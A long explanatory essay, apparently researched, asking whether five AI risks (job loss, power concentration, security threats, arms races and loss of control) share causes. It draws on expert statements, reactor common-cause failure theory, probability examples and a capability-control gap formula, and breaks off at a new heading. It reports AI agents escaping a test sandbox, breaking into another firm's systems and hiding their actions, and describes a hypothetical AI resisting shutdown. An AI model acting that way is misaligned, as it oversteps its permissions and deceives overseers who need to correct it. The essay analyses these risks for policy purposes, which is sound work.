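# Shared causes of AI risks: job loss, power concentration, security threats, arms races and loss of control

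## Which five AI risks are at issue, and why are they discussed together?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people once thought needed a human mind, such as writing, programming and research. A few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, build the strongest systems. Specialists have mostly studied the dangers of these systems one at a time. Labour economists study employment, security researchers study hacking and weapons, political scientists study the balance of power within and between states, and the smaller field of AI safety studies systems that do things nobody asked them to do. Public warnings now tend to list the dangers together. The five that recur are job loss, power concentration, security threats, arms races and loss of control.

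### Basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Because the same model can draft a contract, find a flaw in a bank's software and explain a step in virology, a single release may affect several risks. An AI agent is a model with a goal and some tools, such as a web browser and a command line. It carries out many steps without asking a person about each one. Developers can run hundreds of agents together in a group called a swarm.

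In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI and should you be worried?* (2026), Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology explains alignment as the principle that an AI system takes into account the ethics and goals of the people overseeing it. A misaligned system may be very good at its task but pursue the wrong version of it.

A hazard is anything that could do harm, while risk also takes into account how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. A model that could coach a novice through making a dangerous virus is a hazard, and the size of the risk depends on how many people would try, how often they would succeed and how far the disease would spread. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, relies on much the same distinction when he weighs an objection to his own fears about biological weapons. He grants that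 the unstable people who might want such a weapon may lack the patience for a process that takes months, even with a model guiding them, but answers that the motive has to arise only once.

Catastrophic harm, such as a pandemic that killed a hundred million people, is very large, but humanity may recover from it. Existential harm permanently ends or cripples humanity's future. Human extinction would do this, and so would a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow.

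### The five risks

Job loss here means that AI does so much paid work that many people lose employment, wages or bargaining power. Someone can keep a job and still be worse off if the employer knows that software could do most of the work. In an ordinary slump, a graduate who can't find a first job in finance could try consulting or law, because junior work in all three fields requires similar general abilities. Amodei fears that AI will disrupt all three at once. In 2025 he predicted that it could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. In January 2026 he agreed that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet.

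Power concentration is the risk that AI lets a few people, companies or governments gain control that others can no longer check. Soldiers sometimes refuse a ruler's order to fire on a crowd, but an army of autonomous drones would remove that obstacle. Amodei describes the danger as too few "fingers on the button", because a handful of people could run the whole force without anyone else's cooperation.

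Security threats are deliberate harms that people do with AI or to AI systems, such as cyberattacks, weapons development and the theft of models. In 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its AI in an attack on about 30 companies and government agencies around the world, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. The company thought a Chinese state-sponsored group was very likely responsible.

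An arms race is a contest between states for AI with military or strategic value. Suppose two governments are each developing drone swarms that AI can fly and aim. Each hears that the other will field its swarm by spring, so each cuts short the tests that would show whether its drones can tell a soldier from a farmer. Rivalry between companies is competition, not an arms race, although newspapers call both a "race". Unlike the other four risks, arms races can both do harm themselves and make the other risks worse.

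Loss of control covers AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people cannot correct. It may happen gradually, as when an agency hands decisions to software one after another until nobody on the staff knows how to take them back. It may also happen suddenly. The nearest real case of this dates from the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from the internet. A swarm of about 700 agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI firm, to complete the test, and tried to hide what it had done. ABC News reported that people had deliberately removed safeguards to find out what the models could do. The episode falls well short of the definition, since nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but the agents did do something harmful that no one had asked for.

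That last feature separates loss of control from security threats. The break-in at Hugging Face was a cyberattack by any technical standard, but no person chose the target. In the attack that Anthropic reported, a person chose the 30 or so targets.

### Three lists

Amodei's essay of January 2026 starts from what he calls "powerful AI": a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to do anything a person can do through a computer, and able to work alone on tasks that take weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. Amodei then asks the reader to imagine that a country of 50 million such minds appears around 2027, and that the reader is a national security adviser who has to say what is worrying about it. His five answers are:

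1. Autonomy risks. What does this country want, and could it dominate the world by force or influence?
2. Misuse for destruction. If it does as it is told, could terrorists hire some of its inhabitants?
3. Misuse for seizing power. What if a dictator or a rogue company built it and owns it?
4. Economic disruption. If it only trades peacefully, might it still cause mass unemployment or pile up wealth in very few hands?
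5. Indirect effects. Could the sheer speed of change destabilise the world?

Three months earlier, in October 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* had listed several of the same worries in one sentence of its opening context paragraph: economic obsolescence and disempowerment; losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control; national security risks; and possible human extinction. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. The statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures. The AI Safety Newsletter noted that the signatories include five Nobel laureates and public figures of the left and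 the right.

An earlier appeal, the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk*, asked the world to treat extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and named no other harm from AI. The 2025 appeal listed concerns about jobs and civil liberties as well as extinction. The number of signatures does not show how many people share each concern, because signers endorsed the call for a prohibition, and the concerns appear in the paragraph above it.

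The third list came out of a public debate about slowing AI development. In late July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if that became necessary, as Fortune (2026) reported. Early in September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI capabilities to improve more slowly. He warned that within six to twelve months a swarm like the one in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both publicly agreed with him within hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in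 *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. President Trump disagreed, saying that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* (2026) reported.

Near the start of the September essay, Amodei lists the risks he has in mind, and his list can be compared with the other two.

| Risk | Amodei, January 2026 | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Amodei, September 2026 |
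|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Economic disruption | Economic obsolescence | Economic disruption |
| Power concentration | Misuse for seizing power; concentration of wealth | Disempowerment; losses of freedom and civil liberties | No entry |
| Security threats | Misuse for destruction | National security risks | Cyberattacks and bioterrorism |
| Arms races | No entry | No separate entry | No entry |
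| Loss of control | Autonomy risks | Loss of control; extinction | Losing control of AI systems |

Some of these matches are inexact. "Control" in the 2025 statement might mean people's control over machines or over their own lives, and "national security risks" might include an arms race as well as an attack.

### What the lists leave out

None of the three lists arms races as a separate risk. Amodei treats the rivalry with China as the setting in which the other dangers arise. He wants democracies to stay ahead, would deny the Chinese government advanced chips, and admits that this aim is in real tension with taking time to build AI carefully. An author who treats the race as a condition to be managed is unlikely to count it among the harms to be reduced. Yet a war between two powers armed with AI would be a disaster even if every AI system obeyed its orders. Other writers come closer to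 covering all five risks. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a July 2026 plan in which a slower timeline would lessen the problems of loss of control, concentrated power in countries and companies, and massive job loss. The plan also recommends an international deal to avoid a dangerous race to superintelligence.

The short list in the September essay no longer includes power concentration, although the essay mentions the danger of leaving AI to authoritarian powers. Amodei's critics immediately raised the risk again. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, whom Berkowitz quotes, read the essay as a case for concentrating "enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic".

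People more worried about AI than its author also criticized the January list. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objected that "autonomy risks" is too polite a name for AI taking over. He also complained that the list treats the imaginary country as static, when fifty million geniuses in a datacenter would promptly start building better AI. That complaint is fair to the five questions but less fair to the essay, which describes such a feedback loop at some length before the questions begin. Mowshowitz also found it curious that Amodei puts AI companies only fourth among the actors he fears might seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party, democracies that are competitive in AI, and other undemocratic countries with large datacenters.

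All three lists mainly cover risks from future systems stronger than today's. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) argues that other AI harms are more urgent and should come first, especially while researchers have limited resources. Sauvik Das, who works on AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that the media hype existential risk out of proportion to its likelihood. These doubts are serious, but they apply far more to extinction than to hacking or job loss. The analysts who spoke to ABC News disagreed sharply about runaway AI, but all of them thought substantial harm of some kind was possible.

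### An interested witness

Amodei wrote two of the three lists, and he leads a company that builds the technology he warns about. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to go public when the September essay appeared, and that Amodei's proposals would all benefit Anthropic. Karpf thinks Amodei's concern is sincere but secondary to commercial ambition. Musk is a rival, but his endorsement is not entirely disinterested either, since Anthropic is a major customer for his data center capacity.

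There is good reason to heavily discount Amodei's claims about how likely any of these harms is. A warning that a product may be strong enough to threaten the world is also a claim about how strong the product is, and rules modelled on Anthropic's existing practice would cost Anthropic less than they would cost its rivals. Some of what Amodei writes does go against his interest, such as his "somewhat awkward" admission that AI companies are a danger and need scrutiny.

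The Future of Life Institute and Amodei list nearly the same dangers, though they disagree sharply about what to do. The institute accuses tech companies of pursuing potentially dangerous technology without guardrails or broad public consent, and it wants a ban. In January, Amodei called stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, untenable. Their agreement on the dangers is fair evidence that the list is more than one company's sales pitch. It doesn't show that the dangers are connected in any deeper sense, since people can list things together merely because they all involve AI.

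### Two claims to test

A stronger reason for treating the five together would be that they share causes. The usual candidates are fast growth in what AI can do, competitive pressure, and institutions too weak or slow to govern the result. Amodei writes that a commercial "race to the bottom" can make loss of control, misuse and economic disruption more acute. Karpf, who trusts him on little else, replies, "Yes, absolutely." Their agreement makes the claim worth testing, but it doesn't show how much each cause contributes or whether any single cause contributes to all five.

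The other claim is that people can compare the five risks within one framework. This is difficult because the risks have no common unit. Economists measure job loss in workers and wages, while security agencies count attacks and damage. For loss of control, people often dispute the probability of something that has never happened, and power concentration has no agreed unit.

Whether the five AI risks share causes is a separate question from whether they can be measured on a common scale. Insurers can compare fires with floods, which have largely different causes, because the losses from both can be measured in money. The AI risks might all arise from the same few conditions and still have no common scale. Governments will compare them anyway whenever they decide whether to put additional staff or money into retraining workers, defending networks or testing models.

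## What does it mean for two risks to share a cause?

Two AI risks share a cause when the same condition makes both more likely or more severe. For example, if weak regulation makes both cyberattacks and runaway AI agents more likely, stronger regulation should reduce both risks. People often call risks "linked" in a looser sense, such as when cyberattacks and layoffs happen to grow in the same years. A policy based on that kind of link can fail, because defending networks would not prevent layoffs.

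### Five kinds of link

Two risks share a cause when the same thing makes both more likely, and one risk doesn't have to lead to the other. Suppose a company hears that a rival will release a new model next month, and cuts its own testing from eight weeks to two. The model it ships is more likely to help a criminal plan an attack, which is a security threat, and more likely to do things that nobody asked for, which is a form of loss of control.

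In a cascade, one harm causes the next. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of an AI race that worsens relations between states until an authoritarian regime uses AI to launch a cyberattack on an autonomous weapons system. Here an arms race leads to a security threat, and ending the race in time would prevent an attack that arises this way.

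Amplification is harder to spot because the condition that makes a harm worse doesn't start it. Suppose software displaces a million office workers in each of two similar countries. One government taxes the profits of AI companies and pays for retraining. In the other country, a few companies have become powerful enough to block such a tax. Power concentration didn't cause the job loss there, but it makes the job loss much worse for the workers.

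Amplification can also run in a loop. Pilditch (2024), in *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap*, considers organisations that use language models to plan policy and strategy. On very hard problems, bad advice is hard to spot, so trust grows, oversight weakens and the organisations rely on the models even more. Pilditch argues that the harm multiplies, even though each extra use seems to add only a little, and calls for formal investigation of the loop.

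Accumulation means that small harms add up until a system fails. For example, a power company might replace one experienced control-room engineer a year with an AI agent. No single departure matters much, but after the twelfth, the job losses have led to a loss of control, because nobody left on the staff can run the grid by hand or overrule an agent that goes wrong.

A trade-off arises when a remedy for one risk makes another worse. A government that fears terrorists will get hold of dangerous models might license only three companies to train such models. Thieves then have fewer targets, so security threats fall, but the three companies may gain power that nobody else can check.

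Real events can combine several of these links. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) traces the steps by which AI might lead to disaster and the safeguards that would have to fail along the way. It distinguishes between harms that spread from one area to another and harms that occur together because of shared models, infrastructure or conditions. It also calls for a separate argument for every step, since evidence for one step doesn't automatically support the rest. For example, good evidence that a cyberattack happened doesn't show that an arms race caused it.

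### Why arms races are easy to count twice

An arms race is both one of the five risks and a form of competitive pressure, which is the disadvantage an actor faces when it is more careful than its rivals. Two governments that rush their drone swarms into service make loss of control more likely, and if they then go to war, the race has also led to a separate harm.

Some classifications separate competitive pressure from the harms. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists power concentration and mass unemployment among the risks that build up gradually, but groups race dynamics with accidents, indifference and collective action problems. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise think that competitive pressure often works through other mechanisms, such as weaker evaluation and earlier deployment, and seldom starts a disaster on its own.

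Counting an arms race as both a cause and a harm can inflate the total harm. If a drone swarm rushed into use during an arms race kills a hundred villagers, an analyst who records the deaths under both "arms races" and "loss of control" counts them twice.

Overlapping definitions can also create a correlation where there is no causal link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) describes darts landing at random on a board with a small circle inside a larger one. Every dart that hits the small circle also hits the large one, so the two kinds of hit are correlated, but neither causes the other. Similarly, anyone who defines arms races to include the accidents they lead to will find that arms races and accidents always go together.

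Analysts can avoid this problem by separating the rivalry from its results. They can treat the rivalry itself, with its secrecy and shortened tests, as a cause. The arms race risk then covers only the harm that the rival states do to each other in war. The runaway swarm belongs under loss of control, and a stolen model under security threats. Some cases will still be hard to classify, such as a state's cyberattack on a rival in peacetime. Putting such a case under only one risk matters more than which risk analysts choose.

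### Common-cause failure

Engineers have studied shared causes for decades, especially in nuclear power. A reactor's safety systems need electricity even when the grid goes down, so the plant keeps backup diesel generators. If each generator fails to start once in 100 attempts, and the failures are unrelated, two generators will both fail once in 10,000 attempts. That figure is too low if the same crew services both generators from the same faulty manual.

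The International Electrotechnical Commission, a standards body, defines common-cause failures as failures of several items that result from a single cause and would otherwise be considered independent. Such failures make backups less useful. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* (2018), they require both a shared cause and a coupling factor, which is a condition that lets the cause reach several components. The coupling factor might be a common design, maintenance schedule or staff.

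Failures that share a cause don't have to look alike or happen at the same moment. In one of the NRC's examples, a plant controls its procedures badly, and a worker sets a switch wrongly on one valve. The same weakness could lead a worker to install packing badly on a second valve. An inspector who checks only the second valve's switch will find it in order and may wrongly conclude that the valves have no problem in common.

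Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many different products, are an obvious candidate for a coupling factor in AI. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) warn in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* that small defects in such a model can spread to every setting where people use it, so that safety failures are "correlated and connected". They cite research in which models that produced insecure code also tended to give malicious advice and act deceptively in seemingly unrelated situations. An attack that works on one model may also work on others with a similar architecture.

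The comparison with reactors fits the safeguards against AI risks better than the five risks themselves. One working generator may be enough to save a plant, but avoiding mass unemployment doesn't make up for a pandemic. Safeguards, however, are meant to back one another up. If a company's own tests, an outside audit and a government inspection all rely on the same data from the company, the three together may give little more protection than one.

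Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report on a database of 2,197 reactor events. In 173 of them, every component in a redundant group failed. The main causes of these complete failures were human actions in design or operation, rather than manufacturing faults. Similarly, the shared causes of AI risks may well lie in the habits and incentives of organisations as much as in the models, though reactor data can't establish that.

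### A worked example

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the five risks has a 10% chance of happening over some period. If they are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 41%.

Now suppose the world is in one of two background states. In the bad state, which is 20% likely, competition is fierce and regulators are weak, and each risk has a 40% chance of occurring. In the good state, each has a 2.5% chance. Each risk still has a 10% chance overall, since 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. Within either state, the risks are independent.

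The last two columns of the table show the effects of two policies in this world with a shared cause. One halves the chance of the bad state, from 20% to 10%, while the other halves a single risk and leaves the others unchanged. The expected number of harms is the average over many imaginary repetitions of history.

| | Independent risks | Shared cause | Shared cause, bad state half as likely | Shared cause, one risk halved |
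|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of each risk | 10% | 10% | 6.25% | 5% for one, 10% for the rest |
| At least one happens | 41% | 28% | 20% | 27% |
| Three or more happen | 0.86% | 6.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |
| Expected number of harms | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.45 |

A shared cause makes it more likely that nothing goes wrong, because the harms bunch together in the bad state. It also makes three or more harms about seven times as likely, while the expected number of harms stays at 0.5. Sienicki and Sienicki give the general rule that expected losses add up whether or not the risks are independent, provided that the losses have a common unit and nobody counts a loss twice. They add that when one harm changes the size of another, the loss estimates have to include that interaction.

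The correlation therefore matters to a government that could cope with one crisis but not with three at once, though not to someone who cares only about the average number of harms. One Delphi panel of experts remarked that catastrophic outcomes from AI are probably correlated.

The example also shows how easily people could mistake a common cause for a cascade. After any one harm has happened, the chance that the world is in the bad state rises from 20% to 80%, and the chance of any other given harm rises from 10% to 32.5%. An observer who saw one disaster follow another might wrongly conclude that the first had caused the second.

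Halving the chance of the bad state lowers the expected number of harms by almost four times as much as halving one risk. With these numbers, it would be the better choice even if it took three times the effort. But the calculation leaves out how much effort each option takes, and persuading rival powers to trust each other may be vastly harder than securing a company's servers. The table also counts every harm equally, which nobody would do if one of them were extinction.

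### Decisive and accumulative risk

The two-state example leaves out time, and some disasters may depend on earlier damage. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two routes to an existential catastrophe. Under the decisive hypothesis, the catastrophe is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically caused by a superintelligent AI. Under the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. The accumulative hypothesis differs from gradual disempowerment, in which people might lose their influence without any collapse.

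Kasirzadeh compares the two routes using systems analysis, which studies how the parts of a system affect one another. An analyst looks for an initial disturbance and follows it through the connections between the parts. The effects may grow as they spread, either because one failure overloads the next part or because the effects feed back on themselves. Eventually the system may reach a threshold beyond which even a small push changes how the whole system behaves.

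The standard example of the decisive route is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires computers, which make it better at acquiring everything else, and it resists anyone who might switch it off. The disturbance has a single source and reaches almost every part of society, and nothing is strong enough to stop it.

To illustrate the accumulative route, Kasirzadeh imagines the world in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, and hackers have turned household devices into weapons. Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots break out, and people who no longer trust what they hear can't cooperate to restore order. Regional conflicts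 grow into larger wars. The damage has built up over years, and many AI systems have contributed to it, each mainly in its own area.

Job loss, power concentration, security threats and rivalry between an American and a Chinese bloc all contribute to this collapse. It doesn't require a superintelligence that escapes human control. The story combines several of the links described above, with damage accumulating for years before the blackout sets off a cascade.

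A critic might object that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more tightly connected, and cites COVID-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic supports her claim that shocks now spread quickly, but it is weaker evidence that recovery could become impossible, since most economies did recover.

Another objection is that nobody could track so many small effects. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as an advantage because it would push governments to watch for early warning signs. She also suggests testing the hypothesis with simulations. But she leaves open how to set the thresholds, and without them an official would struggle to tell a society near collapse from one in temporary difficulty.

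The two routes also call for different institutions. Kasirzadeh proposes central control of advanced AI, similar to the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, to prevent a decisive catastrophe. To counter accumulation, she proposes a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She would combine the two, but a central authority strong enough to stop any AI project in the world might itself become a case of power concentration.

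### When to act in a complex system

Kolt and colleagues also consider thresholds and cascades, and draw lessons for regulators from complexity theory, the study of systems with many interacting parts. In such systems, damage to a few parts can spread widely. For instance, a power cut may take down the internet, which then causes further power cuts. The more closely an AI system is connected to others, the further its failures can spread.

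Their main advice is to act early. Closing borders does far more good before a pandemic has spread than after, even though officials know less at that stage. Similarly, a regulator might demand extra safeguards as soon as interim tests show that a model has a dangerous capability. They argue that the harm from delay often multiplies, while the burdens of early action often only add up. They also want rules that change as evidence comes in, and large-scale oversight, which may mean using automated tools to check AI systems.

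Critics often object that such precaution gives up the benefits of new technology. Kolt and colleagues accept that the case for acting early depends on how fast a harm would spread and how closely the systems are connected. By that test, there is a strong case for acting early on a flaw in software that controls water or electricity, and a weaker one for acting early on job loss, which may spread slowly enough for governments to respond as they learn.

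### What would count as evidence?

In a 1956 book, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, then either one causes the other or they have a common cause. His example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. Once we know that the food was bad on a given night, hearing that the leading lady is ill doesn't help us predict whether the leading man is. In Reichenbach's terms, the bad food "screens off" one illness from the other.

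Researchers could look for the same pattern among AI companies. If competitive pressure is a common cause of poor security and unruly agents, the companies under the most pressure should do worse on both. Among companies under equal pressure, those with poor security should have no more trouble with their agents than the others do. If they do have more, one problem may be causing the other, or the two may share another cause. Only a few companies build frontier models, so any such pattern would be hard to detect. There are more countries to compare, but stolen models and computer viruses cross borders, so one country's problems may come from another.

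Timing helps too, since a cause has to come before its effects. In a cascade, one particular harm comes first, whereas two harms with a common cause might appear in either order. But timing misleads when everything is rising. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with high water also tend to have expensive bread, but nobody thinks the two share a cause. A chart showing AI spending, cyberattacks and layoffs all rising together would be equally weak evidence of a shared cause.

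The best evidence would come from changing something and watching what follows. If two rival governments agreed to slow their military AI programmes, and both accidents and thefts of models then became rarer, their rivalry would look like a common cause. If a government improved only its security, and accidents fell along with thefts, it would be more plausible that thefts lead to accidents. But governments rarely change one thing at a time, so even these results would be open to dispute.

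The biggest difficulty is that the world has only one history. Suppose that the troupe's food is bad on 10% of nights, and that each actor falls ill 80% of the time after bad food and 10% of the time otherwise. On a night when both are ill, the chance that the food was bad is about 88%. But to calculate that, someone would have to estimate the other probabilities from many other nights. For reactors, Chatri and colleagues can draw on 209,430 years of operation, added up over all the groups of similar components in the database. Countries pooled their reactor records because many had seen too few failures of their own, but there is no other world whose experience of AI we could add to ours.

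Records of smaller incidents can partly fill the gap. The reactor database includes components that were only partly impaired, and researchers could similarly record escapes from test environments, such as the one at OpenAI, that did little damage. But small incidents may have different causes from large ones. If Kasirzadeh is right about accumulation, a society might also look fairly healthy until shortly before it collapsed.

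Investigators can sometimes trace a shared cause without statistics. British fish and chips and Japanese tempura both seem to descend from a dish that Moors cooked in thirteenth-century Iberia. Sephardic Jews took the recipe to Britain, and Portuguese traders took it to Japan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this case involves no probabilities. Historians found the common origin by tracing the people who carried the recipe. Investigators of an AI accident could likewise trace decisions through a company, and might find that a single order to beat a rival to market had led staff to shorten the safety tests and postpone a security upgrade.

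## How does fast growth in AI capability feed the five risks?

Growth in AI capability is the easiest of the suspected common causes to observe, and it feeds the five risks in two ways. First, a single skill has many uses, so an improvement that developers make for one purpose spreads to others. Second, models improve faster than people write laws, build safeguards and learn new trades. A chess program that got ten times better every year would not be dangerous, because it could only play chess. A general model would affect all five risks even if it improved slowly, though people would have longer to prepare.

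### One skill, five risks

An AI model's general skill at mathematics and code can also be used to find security weaknesses. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps a bank transfer secret and proves who sent it. Because the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, the remedy is to switch to newer "post-quantum" standards, which use different mathematics, rather than to correct code. Both companies had planned to switch in several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027.

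The discovery is clearly a security threat, but officials have given mixed assessments of its size. On December 2, three US federal agencies jointly found no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the National Security Agency, one of the three, issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

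Such knowledge is also valuable to states. A government that could read a rival's diplomatic messages would have a large advantage, and even suspecting this would give the rival reason to speed up its own research. Neither company has suggested that any government has used the weaknesses this way, but other governments can't check whether one has.

The discovery bears on power concentration because so few people know the details. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted US officials on what to disclose and when, and they are withholding their methods. Secrecy is sensible here because publication would help thieves. But The Rupture Brief reasonably objects that two companies, and the officials they consult, now have private knowledge of the internet's weak spots.

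A few weeks earlier, models had helped to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. On October 21 its maintainers shipped emergency fixes for two critical flaws that security researchers had reported after audits with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws leaked early, and organizations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). Within five days attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

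AI is also taking on work that people are paid to do, such as repairing software. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes more than 800 fixes that the company's model Claude made in April 2026. The supervising engineer thought a person would have needed four years to make them. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025.

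Some of that work goes into building the next Claude, which adds to the risk of loss of control. As a model builds more of its successor, people may examine less of the work. An agent that is good at finding flaws may also find them in its own test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in the summer.

A better model doesn't raise all five risks equally. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that abilities improve unevenly, and that an improved model doesn't automatically get broader permissions or more influence. Defenders gain too, as the PHP repairs show. But a developer can't easily keep a model's ability to fix bugs while removing its ability to exploit them, because both start with understanding the same code. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards limit what a model will do without removing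 the underlying ability, and they don't apply to other developers' models.

### The capability-control gap

Finding flaws used to be the slow part of cyber defence. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, an Anthropic effort to find weaknesses in important software, the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic concludes that patching them is now the bottleneck. Engineers still have to test each patch, and thousands of organisations may then have to install it.

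Sienicki and Sienicki describe the general problem as a capability-control gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI(t) stands for the consequential things that AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) stands for the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to evaluate, monitor, constrain and interrupt those systems. If C_AI grows faster than C_control (dC_AI/dt > dC_control/dt), the gap G between them widens (dG/dt > 0).

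Sienicki and Sienicki draw only limited conclusions from this arithmetic. A gap can widen for some time without danger if the safeguards started with plenty in reserve. A constant or even narrowing gap may be unsafe if the safeguards were never adequate. Neither the gap's size nor its growth rate gives the probability of a disaster.

They also insist that the formula measures nothing until both terms are in the same unit. Suppose that a model's score on a capability index rises from 100 to 150 in a year, while the share of AI agents' risky actions that people check rises from 50% to 60%. To subtract one from the other, an analyst might convert both to a scale from 0 to 1. If the index has a maximum of 200, capability rises by 0.25 and control by 0.10, so the gap widens. If the maximum is 1,000, capability rises by only 0.05 and the gap narrows, even though the model and the amount of checking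 are the same in both cases.

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that it is better to express capability as the demand it places on a particular safeguard. This works for patching because the demand and the maintainers' capacity can both be measured in flaws per week. If models find 300 serious flaws a week in some software and its maintainers can repair 200, the backlog grows by 100 a week. It is much harder to think of a unit for a labour market or a legislature. Even where units exist, Sienicki and Sienicki would usually keep the safeguards separate, since improvements in some could hide a disastrous weakness in another if they were combined into a single total.

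Each term is hard to measure even by itself. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills that matter for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. For control, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how companies allocate computing power.

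Even evaluators with private access can remain uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

### How fast are models improving?

One measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks a model can reliably finish alone, measured by how long a person would need. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months on an earlier trend. In early 2025 Claude Sonnet 3.7 managed software tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, an increase of three doublings.

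Suppose a parliament drafts a law for AI models that can do 12-hour tasks, and the law takes effect two years later. If the trend holds, models will by then manage tasks 64 times as long, or more than four months of full-time work. Sienicki and Sienicki call this control lag, meaning that consequential changes arrive faster than people can assess and respond to them. They add that lag needn't cause harm, because a developer can postpone a release until the safeguards are ready.

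Progress has also sped up on a broader measure, an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. The group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on the index began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

Bigger computers explain less of this progress than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that capabilities have grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that get more from the same computing power. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced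 the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

Regulators have used a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models need scrutiny. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it backed California's AI safety bill, SB 53. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish now warns that the threshold alone could miss some highly capable models, and that reliance on it left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic suggests lowering the threshold to 10²⁵. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years.

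### AI that helps to build AI

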